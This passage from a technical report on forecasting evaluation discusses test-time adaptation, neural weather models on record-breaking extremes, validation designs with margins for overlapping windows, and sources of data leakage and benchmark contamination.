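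Updating a model can improve its forecasts in familiar conditions but worsen them in the conditions where it most needs to improve. Bishi and colleagues trained an adapter for Chronos-2 that updates itself from each input window without needing future values. The adapter lowered the weekday validation loss by 13%, but it raised the mean absolute error on the difficult weekends from 26.1 to 27.8.

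Anyone using adaptation should also run the frozen model for comparison. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) records the average difference in error between the two, how often the adapted model is worse, and by how much in those cases. Some methods limit how much adaptation can hurt accuracy. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* multiplies its correction by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the output stays close to the frozen forecast when that number is small. Other methods periodically reset the weights because errors can accumulate under continual adaptation until the forecasts collapse, as *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes.

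### Weather beyond the training record

An event stronger than any in the training data is an extreme covariate shift. The training data has no similar examples to reweight, so accuracy depends on how the network extrapolates. Weather forecasting has the most evidence on this, because neural models trained on decades of reconstructed global weather now match or beat physics-based models on most average scores.

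The most direct test comes from Sun and colleagues (2025), who removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of the neural model FourCastNet. The resulting model struggled to predict Category 5 storms, the most intense, according to a review of 73 studies, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

The review also describes a global comparison by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record of the training period. Three neural models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model, across all cases, but HRES was better on the record-breaking cases at nearly all lead times. The neural models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the shortfall grew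 with the margin by which the record was broken.

That growing shortfall is weaker evidence of failed extrapolation than it seems. These neural models output a single forecast close to the mean of the possible outcomes, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect mean forecast is too low on days selected because they turned out extreme. Suppose the best forecast for certain days is 38 °C and outcomes vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Even though the forecast is perfect, outcomes average 3.1 °C above it on the days that exceed 40 °C and 4.7 °C above it on the days that exceed 42 °C.

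A fairer test measures how much probability a forecaster gave to a record, and counts false alarms as well as misses. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran such a test for 2022, comparing four neural models that produce many possible forecasts with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. Their score measured error only in the part of the forecast distribution beyond the local record. Two days ahead, the neural models' errors were 18% to 34% lower for heat records and 34% to 41% lower for cold ones. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat shrank to between 2% and 10%. For wind, one of the four models was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

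The neural models' advantage for heat grew to between 55% and 62% at thresholds far beyond the record, but only 28 observed cases exceeded those thresholds. Much of this gain came from fewer false alarms, as the physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred. On the 28 observed cases, three of the four neural models did worse than the ensemble by the same score.

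The ranking of models can also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the earlier type of comparison for 2020, the ranking on temperature records changed depending on whether they measured errors against the reconstruction used for training or against the European centre's own analysis. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that their probabilistic neural models beat the same physics-based ensemble on record heat in all regions and at all lead times they tested. They confirmed this result with weather station data, which avoid the problem of choosing between the two references.

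Two other papers help reconcile these findings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that HRES and the neural models contain similar amounts of information about extremes, and that their rankings differ mostly because each metric penalizes a different kind of miscalibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model in the same way and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. The evidence now favours the neural models for heat but is still mixed for the strongest winds.

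A local record may also fall well within the range of a global model's training data. In 2024, rain in Dubai reached about twice the regional maximum in the training data, and GraphCast and another neural model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar events elsewhere in the training data. The Category 5 experiment was a harder test because it removed strong cyclones from the training data for all regions.

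Ordinary validation is a poor test of forecasts for events stronger than any in the record because, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, there is almost no data in that range. If the record is long, a researcher can instead train one network without the strongest events and another without the same number of ordinary events, then compare their errors on the strongest events of a later period. If the first network is much worse, the forecaster depends on having seen events of that strength, and its forecasts of events stronger than any in the full record deserve little trust.

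## Choosing validation data that predict the later result

The validation set has to represent the future, except for events beyond the record. Researchers use validation error to choose among candidate networks and stopping epochs, and to estimate the chosen network's later error. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) explains that a validation design can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other. If a design understates every candidate's error by the same 10%, it still ranks the candidates correctly, even though the estimated error is too low. If its results vary widely from one sample to the next, the estimate may be right on average, but the researcher may still pick a poor network by chance.

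### Six designs on a record of 100 weeks

Suppose a researcher has 100 weeks of data before the test period. The simplest design is a single final holdout, with weeks 1 to 80 used for training and weeks 81 to 100 for validation. It needs one training run and, as in real use, the network predicts the future from the past. But the validation error depends on whatever happened in those 20 weeks. It also tends to be too high, because the network has learned from only 80 weeks and a final network could learn from all 100.

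Repeated holdout averages the error over several validation periods, so the estimate depends less on any one of them. The researcher picks a random split point between weeks 60 and 90, trains on the 60 weeks before it, validates on the 10 weeks after it, and repeats this five or ten times. Each network trains on even less data than in a single holdout, so the error estimate can be noticeably too high when the record is short.

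In a rolling-origin design with an expanding window, the split point moves forward after each round. For example, one network trains on weeks 1 to 40 and validates on weeks 41 to 52, a new network trains on weeks 1 to 52 and validates on weeks 53 to 64, and so on until the fifth trains on weeks 1 to 88. The early networks have little data, which raises the average error. The five scores are also not independent, because every training set includes weeks 1 to 40. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of one ship's fuel use, therefore also tried three separate blocks, with the first 90% of each for training and the rest for validation. The spread of the three scores shows how consistent a model is from one voyage or season to another, but each model trains on less than a third of the record.

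A fixed-length window drops old weeks as it adds new ones. The second network trains on weeks 13 to 52 and the last on weeks 49 to 88. All five networks have the same amount of data, so a change in error from block to block can't come from a growing training set. This design suits series whose old data have become misleading, but it discards useful data otherwise.

Shuffled k-fold cross-validation ignores time order because it assigns windows at random to k groups, called folds. The researcher trains on all but one fold, validates on the remaining one, and repeats this for each fold. In a five-fold split, 96% of held-out windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so a network can score well by memorizing.

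Blocked k-fold cross-validation keeps time order within each fold. The researcher cuts the record into five blocks of 20 weeks and validates on each block in turn, after training on the other four and leaving out a margin around the validation block. Every week is used once for validation, but four of the five networks train on weeks that come after their validation block. If the series is drifting, those later weeks make the validation error lower than it would be in real forecasting, where only past data are available.

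The table shows how much training each design requires, measured in full-length runs. One full-length run means training one network on all 100 weeks for a given number of epochs.

| Design | Networks to train | Cost in full-length runs | Usual bias on real series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single final holdout | 1 | 0.8 | Error too high |
| Repeated holdout, five repeats | 5 | 3.0 | Error too high |
| Rolling origin, expanding window | 5 | 3.2 | Error too high |
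| Rolling origin, fixed window | 5 | 2.0 | Error too high |
| Shuffled five-fold | 5 | 4.0 | Error too low |
| Blocked five-fold with margins | 5 | Just under 4.0 | Error too low if the series drifts |

Comparing 20 settings with three seeds each takes the equivalent of 48 full-length runs with a single holdout and 240 with five-fold cross-validation. A common compromise is to screen all 20 settings with a single holdout and use five-fold cross-validation only for the best few.

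*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) measured how much shuffling biased the validation error of a model built from decision trees. Shuffled ten-fold cross-validation gave a normalized error of 11.02%, while three designs that accounted for time order gave 11.61% to 11.69%. When the model's only inputs were weather data, the errors from all the designs were within 0.25 percentage points of each other. Shuffling therefore lowered the measured error mainly through inputs that neighbouring hours shared. The bias is probably larger for a network that reads long overlapping windows, because its examples share far more of their inputs.

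### Margins for L = 96 and H = 24

A window with origin t has inputs from t − 95 to t and targets from t + 1 to t + 24. Let v be the first validation origin in a forward split. A real forecaster at v would know only the values up to v. A training window with origin u has its last target at u + 24, so u can be at most v − 24. The researcher therefore skips the 23 origins from v − 23 to v − 1, or H − 1 origins for a horizon of H. Without this gap, the training targets would include the values from v + 1 to v + 23, which the model is supposed to predict in the first validation window.

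The inputs of the validation windows may extend back into the training data. At v, the 96 inputs are values the network was trained to predict, but a forecaster in real use would have them too. Requiring inputs from outside the training data would discard the first 96 validation origins for no benefit.

A validation block in the middle of the series needs wider gaps around it, because training windows also lie after it. Let e be the block's last origin, so its last target is at e + 24. A later training window with origin u has inputs starting at u − 95, so its inputs avoid the validation targets only if u is at least e + 120. The researcher must therefore skip 119 origins after the block, or L + H − 1 in general. Before the block, skipping 23 origins is enough to keep the targets apart, as in the forward split. Skipping 119 there as well ensures that no training window shares any values with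 a validation window.

Two such margins remove only 238 of the 8,521 windows in 8,640 training hours, the length of the ETTh1 training set. With L = H = 720, they would remove 2,878 of the 5,761 windows outside a middle block, leaving each network only half of its training data. The margins keep training and validation windows from sharing values, but windows much further apart than 119 hours can still be correlated, for example during a three-week heat wave. Slowly changing series therefore need wider margins.

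Schnaubelt's printed formula for blocked cross-validation with margins removes the margin from the validation block but leaves those values in the training set. Code that copies the formula therefore leaves no gap between the training and validation data.

When one network forecasts many series, a researcher can also hold out whole series. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes holdout, repeated holdout, bootstrap and k-fold versions, which typically put 60% to 80% of the series in a single training set. This design estimates the error on a new series, such as sales at a newly opened shop. It predicts next year's error on the existing series poorly, because the training and held-out series cover the same dates and may reflect the same heat wave or recession.

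### Comparisons on real series

Researchers usually compare validation designs by hiding the last part of each series and using each design to estimate the model's error from the rest. They then retrain the model on all of that visible data, measure its error on the hidden part, and check which design's estimate was closest.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 validation designs on 62 real series, mostly a few thousand half-hourly, hourly or daily values long. The model was a set of regression rules that predicted one step ahead from past values. The designs used only the first 70% of each series, and each repeated design used ten folds or repeats. A statistical test classed 31 series as stationary (mean, variance and autocovariance constant over time) and the other 31 as non-stationary.

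On the stationary series, shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, shuffled cross-validation was among the worst designs, and single and repeated holdout were the best. Cross-validation generally underestimated the error, while the holdout and rolling designs overestimated it. Two other kinds of model led to similar conclusions. Cerqueira et al. (2020) extended the comparison to 174 real series in the journal version, *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*. They accept blocked cross-validation for stationary series and still recommend repeated holdout for the others.

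Doll, Liesch and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion using neural networks in *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*. They trained a convolutional network and an LSTM, each from ten seeds, to forecast the next week's water level in 100 German wells, half of them with stationary water levels. The inputs were the previous 52 weeks of weather, without past water levels. The hidden part was the last 20% of each 30-year record. The table gives the median absolute difference, in centimetres, between the error that each design estimated and the error on the hidden part. The typical test error was about 15 cm.

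| Wells | Network | Single holdout | Repeated holdout | Blocked five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Convolutional | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stationary | LSTM | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-stationary | Convolutional | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-stationary | LSTM | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Blocked cross-validation was the most accurate design, or tied for it, in every row, including the non-stationary wells. One well shows why a single holdout did badly. Its holdout period was 2010 to 2014, when the water was unusually high and the LSTM forecast it poorly, so the estimate missed the test error by 12 cm. Blocked cross-validation averaged those years with the two decades before and missed by 3 cm. In a few wells where weather could not explain changes in the water level, every design missed by more than half a metre.

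The validation design can also affect which model looks best. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compared XGBoost, which combines decision trees, with SARIMA, a seasonal statistical model, on daily air pollution. XGBoost did better on a single split. When the forecast origin moved forward month by month, SARIMA was better at all seven horizons, and its skill rose from 0.03 one day ahead to 0.20 six days ahead.

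### Simulated series that change slowly

Nobody knows exactly what changed in a real series, so Schnaubelt simulated autoregressive series of 10,000 values in which one property changed in a known way, with 1,000 series for each kind of change. He held out the last 20% of each series and compared eight validation designs for three models. The results below are for a small neural network that predicted the next value from the last five. Each figure is the root mean squared difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and actual share of variance left unexplained.

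| What changes | Last 10% | Shuffled ten-fold | Blocked ten-fold | Expanding window, next block | Expanding window, all later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Level jumps at random | 10.8 | 16.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Coefficients decline by 10% | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Coefficients jump at random | 8.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| Coefficients follow a cycle | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

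Without drift, cross-validation was the most accurate because it made the best use of the data. When the coefficients changed and did not return to earlier values, the forward designs did better, and when the coefficients jumped randomly, validating on only the last 10% of the data did best. When the coefficients followed a cycle, cross-validation again did better. Adding margins to the blocked design made almost no difference, as expected with only five lags and blocks of 800 values.

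Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a first-order autoregression. If a model learns from n values when the coefficient is φ and then forecasts when the coefficient is φ′, the share of variance it explains is roughly

$$\varphi'^2-(\varphi'-\varphi)^2-\frac{1-\varphi^2}{n}.$$

The full expression also has a small term for change within the training period. The middle term is the penalty for drift and the last is the penalty for estimation error. If φ is 0.80 and φ′ is 0.75, the drift penalty is 0.0025. The estimation penalty is larger than this with 100 training values (0.0036) and smaller with 1,000 (0.00036). Cross-validation keeps n large but trains on both sides of the validation block, so its error estimate misses the drift. Forward designs include the drift but train on fewer values.

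The best design should therefore depend on the strength of the drift and the length of the series, as it did in the simulations. With a linear model and 10,000 values, all designs except validating on the last 10% of the series performed similarly when the coefficients declined by less than about 6% over the series. Forward designs were best for declines between 6% and 18%, and validating on the last 10% was best for larger declines. With the decline fixed at 10%, blocked cross-validation was best on series shorter than about 2,000 values.

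Schnaubelt then tested the designs on real data by predicting whether each of 250 stocks would beat the median return the next day. Shuffled cross-validation gave the least accurate error estimates for all three models. It understated the error rate of the random forest by 0.89 percentage points and that of the neural network by only 0.43. This difference could change the models' ranking, because it would have given the random forest a false advantage of almost half a percentage point on a task where typical accuracy is about 54%.

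### Why the studies disagree

Doll et al. and Cerqueira et al. give opposite advice for non-stationary series, partly because their models use different inputs. In an autoregressive forecaster, the target values in a validation block are also inputs to the training windows just after it. A network whose only inputs are weather data never receives past water levels, so this kind of leakage can't occur. The physical relation between weather and groundwater is also fairly stable, so training on later years gives the network little unfair advantage in predicting earlier ones.

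Non-stationary series also differ in whether old conditions return. Doll and colleagues describe a well whose water level rose to a peak in the mid-1990s, fell until 2008 and then climbed back to its earlier height. The series fails a stationarity test, but its old conditions return, as they do in Schnaubelt's cyclical series, where cross-validation did well. Many of the series that Cerqueira and colleagues used may have changed permanently.

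Each well had only about 1,250 weekly values before the hidden part, which is in the range where Schnaubelt's results favour blocked cross-validation. Cerqueira and colleagues tried lengths from 100 to 3,000 values and found no effect of length on the designs, but they used stationary simulated series, which have no drift to weigh against the extra data.

None of these studies used a network that forecasts many steps from long overlapping windows. Cerqueira and colleagues did not use a network, Schnaubelt's network had ten hidden units and five lags, and the groundwater networks forecast one week ahead. The advice about drift probably applies to such networks too, but the good results for shuffled cross-validation on stationary series probably do not, because long windows overlap much more.

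### Training on the latest data or validating on them

The latest data before the test period are usually the most similar to it, so they are the best data for both validation and training. The standard ETT split uses the last four months before the test period only for validation, so the tested model is not trained on the most recent quarter of the available history. The time between the end of the training data and the start of the test period is the training lag.

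The split also makes the validation and test sets differ in the age of the training data, which are up to four months old when the network forecasts the validation months and four to eight months old when it forecasts the test months. If errors grow as the model ages, the validation error will be lower than the test error, a problem called validation bias, and settings whose errors grow quickly may look good.

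Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured both effects on tables of dated records, such as deliveries and insurance quotes. The benchmark's usual split trained on the earlier records, validated on later ones and tested on the latest. They changed one thing at a time for three kinds of network:

- Moving the training data next to the test period, with the same validation and test sets, improved results by 1.62% on average.
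- Keeping the training and test sets but choosing validation data whose distance from the training data was closer to that of the test data improved them by 0.59%.
- With the training data next to the test period, moving the validation set from after the training data to before them cost 0.91%, which is less than the gain from removing the lag.

They then compared complete splits for 11 methods, including tree ensembles. A random split, which ignores dates, beat the usual chronological split by 2.17% on average. Their own split trains on the latest records and validates on the oldest, keeping them about as far apart as the training and test data. It beat the chronological split by 2.18%. The random split and theirs differed mainly in stability, as the standard deviation of the scores rose by 154% with the random split and by 17% with theirs.

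This is evidence about which split leads to the best final model, not evidence that a random split gives an accurate validation error, and the result may not hold for forecasting windows. Each row of such a table typically describes a separate event, so a random split rarely puts the same outcome on both sides. With overlapping windows, a random split puts nearly every held-out outcome in the training set too. As the network memorizes its training windows, its error on their near-copies in the validation set keeps falling, so early stopping can let it train far too long. Building windows before splitting is therefore a form of leakage.

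Validating on the oldest data is possible with windows, but it needs a gap of 119 origins between the validation and training windows when L = 96 and H = 24. It also assumes that the series changes about as much between the oldest data and the training data as it will between the training data and the test period. Cai and Ye found this to be roughly true in their tables. The assumption would fail for a series that was calm for years and then changed suddenly.

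### Early stopping on an unusual period

Early stopping can end training at the wrong point if the validation period is unlike the test period. This is a risk on ETT, where the test months include winter and the validation months do not. The only earlier winter is in the first training year, and validating on it with a forward design would leave only four months of training data. Blocked cross-validation can validate on that winter and train on most of the other months, which is a good reason to use it on short seasonal records even if the series drifts a little.

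Using several validation blocks also shows the researcher how much the stopping point varies. Suppose five blocks in time order have their lowest errors at epochs 8, 7, 9, 8 and 3. The median is 8, but a researcher who validated only on the last block would stop at epoch 3. That early minimum could come from a few unusual weeks or from a lasting change that makes older patterns harmful. Retraining and validating separately on each half of the last block can help to tell which, since a lasting change should affect both halves. If the validation curve is nearly flat between epochs 3 and 8, the choice hardly matters.

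Doll and colleagues found that the choice of validation design hardly affected the final network's test error, although the designs differed in how well they predicted that error. Each design produced its own number of epochs, and they retrained the networks on all the visible data with each number. The median test error was 15 cm for the convolutional network with every design, and 14 or 15 cm for the LSTM. The finding may not extend to choices with larger consequences, such as the size of the network or its look-back window.

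### Refitting on all the data

After choosing the settings, the researcher can train a new network on everything before the test period, including the validation data. This removes most of the conflict between using the latest data for training and using them for validation. The test months then directly follow the training data, as the validation months did during selection.

1. Run the chosen design and record the best settings and the best epoch for each validation block and seed.
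2. Take the median of the best epochs.
3. Train new networks from several seeds on all the data before the test period, with those settings and that number of epochs.
4. Average their forecasts and compute the test error once.

An epoch over more data contains more weight updates, so a researcher who refits on the training and validation data together can keep either the number of epochs or the number of updates, but not both. With L = 96, H = 24 and batches of 32, an epoch over the twelve ETTh1 training months has 267 updates, and one over the sixteen months that include the validation set has 357. Eight epochs would therefore mean 2,856 updates instead of 2,136, and six would keep the number about the same. Doll and colleagues kept the number of epochs, which is reasonable because a network usually takes longer to overfit a larger dataset. If the two choices give clearly different forecasts,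 the researcher can try both on an earlier part of the record, where later data are available to judge them.

A refitted network has no validation data left, so a failed training run can be detected only from its fitted error and its disagreement with the other seeds. Some researchers hold out a small recent slice to catch such failures. Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, trained an LSTM on the latest 365 days at each forecast origin and used the last 10% of its training sequences for early stopping. The data used to fit the weights therefore end about five weeks before the forecast, compared with four months on ETT.

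The validation error was measured on networks trained on less data than the refitted network, so it evaluates the training procedure rather than the final weights. On a stable series, it should slightly overestimate the refitted network's error.

### Separating forecast origins from training runs

Retraining at every forecast origin can take a lot of compute. Vasulkar and colleagues chose their LSTM's settings from 72 candidates, each scored on 90 consecutive days with daily retraining, which took 6,480 training runs. The chosen network had a mean absolute error of 30.8 kWh in the 57-day test, compared with 35.3 kWh for repeating the previous week and 22.5 kWh for XGBoost. A search that large is practical for a small network on one building, but not for most deep forecasters.

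The forecast origin can move forward every day while the model is retrained only once a month. The score then covers many origins with few training runs, and many organizations use their forecasters this way. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, measured the effect of retraining less often on two collections of retail sales, using averages of two to five machine-learning models. Retraining every two weeks instead of every week cut computing time by about a third on daily data and nearly half on weekly data. Accuracy stayed almost the same for the combinations of the most accurate models. With no retraining for a year, the combinations of the fastest models lost less than 3% in accuracy. Zanotti attributes this partly to the stability of the sales data, so the saving may be smaller on a series that drifts.

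Validation should use the retraining schedule planned for real use. If a forecaster will be retrained monthly but is retrained daily during validation, it will look more accurate in validation than it will be in use.

### Which design to use

The choice of validation data depends on how long the record is, how the series drifts and how many times the researcher can train the model. The researcher can get a first idea of the drift by training on equally long stretches of older and newer data, as in a test for outdated data.

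| Situation | Design |
|---|---|
| Short record, with little drift or conditions that return | Blocked five-fold with margins of L + H − 1 |
| Long record with steady drift | Rolling origin with an expanding window and a gap of H − 1 |
| Long record in which old data make forecasts worse | Rolling origin with a fixed window and a gap of H − 1 |
| A recent lasting change, or very strong drift | The latest block only, kept short |
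| Only one training run per setting is affordable | Single final holdout, covering the same season as the test if possible |

After using any of these methods, the researcher should refit the model on all the data that precede the test period. "Short" has no exact definition. Schnaubelt's boundary of about 2,000 values applies to a 10% drift and a model with five lags. A network with thousands of weights and long windows needs far more data before estimation error stops mattering, so its boundary is probably much higher. The table omits shuffled cross-validation because, for overlapping windows, it has no advantage that would justify its bias.

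If the record is long enough, a researcher can compare validation designs directly by treating an earlier stretch as the test period. They apply two or three designs to the data before it, refit the model, and see which design's error estimate was closest to the model's error on that stretch. One such trial can mislead as easily as a single holdout, so the comparison is worth repeating at three or four points in the record.

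## Leakage and repeated selection

A validation design can respect time order and still underestimate a forecaster's error, which hides the gap until real use. Suppose a forecaster has an error of 0.30 on its training data and 0.33 on held-out data, but 0.50 in its first months of use. The series may have changed, or the held-out error may have been too low from the start. One possible reason for a held-out error that is too low is leakage, where the model or its designer receives information that would not be available when a real forecast is made. Another is repeated selection, where the researcher compares many networks on the same held-out data and keeps the one that happened to do best.

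### Replacing the future with random numbers

Two tests catch most of the leaks that arise in code.

1. Pick about 100 forecast origins in the test period. For each one, replace every raw value after the origin with random numbers, rerun all the preprocessing, and compare the resulting input window with the one in the original evaluation. The two should be identical. Inputs that people really do know in advance, such as the calendar, stay as they are.
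2. Replace the whole test period with random numbers and retrain the network from the same seed. The weights should not change. Some graphics processors give slightly different results on every run, so the researcher should first check how much two identical runs differ.

Neither test can detect future information that is already in the raw data, such as an agency's revised figures, or in the weights of a pretrained model.

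### Windows built before splitting

As the previous section showed, building overlapping windows before splitting the data can put held-out values in the training set. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured the effect with an LSTM that forecast daily mean temperature from the previous ten days, using a 1,462-day record. They compared windows built from the whole record with windows built separately within each part, under two chronological splits and unshuffled ten-fold cross-validation. Each cell gives the root mean squared error with separately built windows, the error with windows built before splitting, and the apparent improvement.

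| Days ahead | Train/test, 80/20 | Train/validation/test, 70/10/20 | Ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.660 → 1.657 (0.2%) | 1.685 → 1.652 (1.9%) | 1.936 → 1.865 (3.7%) |
| 2 | 1.753 → 1.796 (−2.5%) | 1.880 → 1.849 (1.6%) | 2.087 → 1.684 (19.3%) |
| 3 | 2.033 → 1.980 (2.6%) | 2.610 → 2.480 (5.0%) | 2.893 → 2.299 (20.5%) |

In ten-fold cross-validation, test data can leak into training because training windows just after a held-out block include that block's values in their inputs. Very little can leak in a chronological split because only the last one or two training targets fall after the first test origin.

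The 20% figure is less certain. The two-day error with separately built windows had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs. When windows were built before the data were split into folds, the network's error was lower two days ahead (1.684) than one day ahead (1.865), which is implausible. Building windows inside each fold also discards at least the first ten days of every 146-day fold, so the two conditions are scored on different days. The study covers one temperature series, and its estimates of the effect's size may not carry over to others.

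Researchers can check for this leak by recording the dates of each window's inputs and targets and confirming that no held-out target date appears in any training window. The margins described earlier guarantee that none does.

### Preprocessing on the whole series

Smoothing, decomposing or normalizing a whole series before splitting it can leak too, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn. A three-day centred average shows how badly. The average for today is

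$$s_t=\frac{x_{t-1}+x_t+x_{t+1}}{3},$$

which includes tomorrow's value. A model that receives $s_t$ together with the raw values for today and yesterday can calculate tomorrow's value exactly, as $3s_t-x_t-x_{t-1}$. On white noise with variance 1, no honest forecast can have an expected MSE below 1, but this model's MSE is 0.

Wavelet transforms and mode decomposition split a series into slow and fast components, and they can leak future values over longer distances. A slow wavelet component usually averages many values before and after each time step. Empirical mode decomposition draws curves through the peaks and troughs of a series, and a peak is identifiable only after the series has turned down.

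The decomposition has to use only the data up to each forecast origin, which means running it 2,785 times for the ETTh1 test period at a horizon of 96. Splitting the data first is not enough, because decomposing the whole test period at once lets later test values affect the components in each test window. When the decomposition stops at the origin, the latest component values are less reliable because there are no later data to help estimate them, so the network should train on components computed in the same way.

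Filling gaps by interpolation can leak a future value into a forecaster's inputs. Suppose a sensor reads 10, fails for two hours and then reads 16. Linear interpolation fills the gap with 12 and 14. A forecaster whose origin is the second missing hour can continue the line and predict 16 exactly. In real use, the 16 would not yet be known, so the forecaster would have only the 10.

Scaling usually leaks less, because it passes on only one or two numbers per channel. Suppose the training mean is 10, the test mean is 14, and the test period is a fifth of the record, so the overall mean is 10.8. If a forecaster always predicts the mean used for scaling, the shift in mean adds 16 to its mean squared error when that mean comes from the training data and 10.2 when it comes from the whole series. A forecaster that follows recent values closely would gain almost nothing from the leak.

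### Inputs that arrive late or change later

A data file can include inputs for a given day that would not have been available when the forecast was made. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day, so it can't run before midnight. Users who work from nine to five would only get the forecast the next morning, on the day it is meant to predict. Ending each "day" at 5 p.m. would solve this, though it may cause other problems.

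Leakage from revised data is hard to notice. Health agencies update their flu counts for weeks as late reports come in, and statistical offices revise economic figures for years. A network trained on the final figures learns to rely too much on the latest value, which is still provisional when the network is used. The same problem arises when a solar or electricity forecaster is trained on observed weather but receives weather forecasts in use.

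The researcher should record when each input value first became available and delay the input to match. For revised series, the evaluation needs the figures as published at each forecast origin. If no archive exists, the researcher can save the published figures for a few months, measure how much they change, and add errors of that size to the latest inputs in the test. The drop in skill shows roughly how much the final figures inflated the measured skill.

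### The same patient on both sides of the split

Medical and industrial datasets often contain many windows from each patient or machine. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, separated the effect of familiarity with a patient from the effect of overlap between windows. The data are 306 recordings of the forces under the feet of 165 people walking, some with Parkinson's disease, and yield 51,129 windows. A forecaster sees 1.28 seconds of 18 force signals and predicts a 0.32-second stretch starting 0.16 seconds later.

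The first split assigns windows at random. The second cuts each recording into blocks with gaps between them, so that training and test windows share no values but still come from the same recordings. The third holds out whole patients. The table gives each forecaster's MSE divided by the training variance.

| Forecaster | Random windows | Blocked windows | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
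| Fully connected network | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Ridge regression | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |
| Last value repeated | 2.922 | 2.921 | 2.932 |

The GRU's error rose by 0.073 between the first split and the last. Removing the overlap accounts for only 0.017 of this, and the other 0.057 appeared when the model was tested on new patients. Repeating the last value gave nearly the same error on all three test sets, which suggests that they were about equally hard.

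The split also changed the ranking of the three networks. The GRU was the best on random and blocked windows and the worst on new patients, so a researcher who chose by either of the first two splits would have picked the wrong network for a clinic.

Subramanian also examined the 54 people with more than one recording. When the training data included a different recording of the same person, the GRU's error on the test recording fell from 0.218 to 0.156. The other two networks' errors fell by about 0.025 and 0.023, and the last-value forecast became slightly worse. The comparison of splits used a single random seed, but the GRU's error on held-out patients varied by only about 0.002 between seeds.

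Whether familiarity with the test patients counts as leakage depends on how the forecaster will be used. If a hospital will forecast only for patients already in its records, the right test is to train on each patient's earlier recordings and score forecasts of the later ones. Holding out whole patients would overstate the error.

### Related series that share a shock

A model trained on many series can learn about the future of one series from another. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this happens easily in forecasting competitions whose series cover different dates. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in forecasting Madrid metro ridership without any metro data in training. The mean absolute error was 439 when the bus, road and train series used for training stopped at the start of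 the metro test period, and 248 when they continued through it.

Meyer and colleagues then tested whether the effect survives when related series are a small part of the training data. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500 index during the crash of early 2020. One version used stock data up to December 2019 and the other up to December 2020. Until the beginning of May, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190, against 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two were equal. A 12% advantage in a single crash is modest evidence, but it appeared even though stock data made up less than 1% of the training observations.

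Cutting every training series at the same date prevents the leak. Researchers can test for the leak by training once with this cut-off and once without it, then comparing errors on the same test period.

### Pretrained forecasters that have seen the benchmark

Users of a pretrained forecaster usually can't impose a cut-off or inspect the training data. Meyer and colleagues traced which datasets the developers of 22 such models had used for training and testing. Only 6% of the 401 datasets had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Many papers treat the ETT series as unseen test data, but other models were trained on some of these series.

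Dataset names don't reliably show whether two collections overlap. The Electricity dataset is called "ECL" in one collection, and Elecdemand is part of Australian Electricity Demand with every value divided by 1,000. Conversely, two collections contain a ride-hailing dataset with the same name, but one has Uber's trips and the other Lyft's. *It's TIME* adds that a person can't recognize a familiar time series by reading it, as they might with text.

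The contamination affects results given earlier in this report. Bishi and colleagues found two of their three traffic datasets, PEMS-BAY and LargeST, in a public pretraining collection released with the Moirai model. They couldn't check whether Chronos-2 and TimesFM had also trained on these datasets, because the developers have not published their pretraining collections. Contamination should affect their weekday-weekend comparison less than it would affect a ranking of models, since both kinds of day come from the same dataset.

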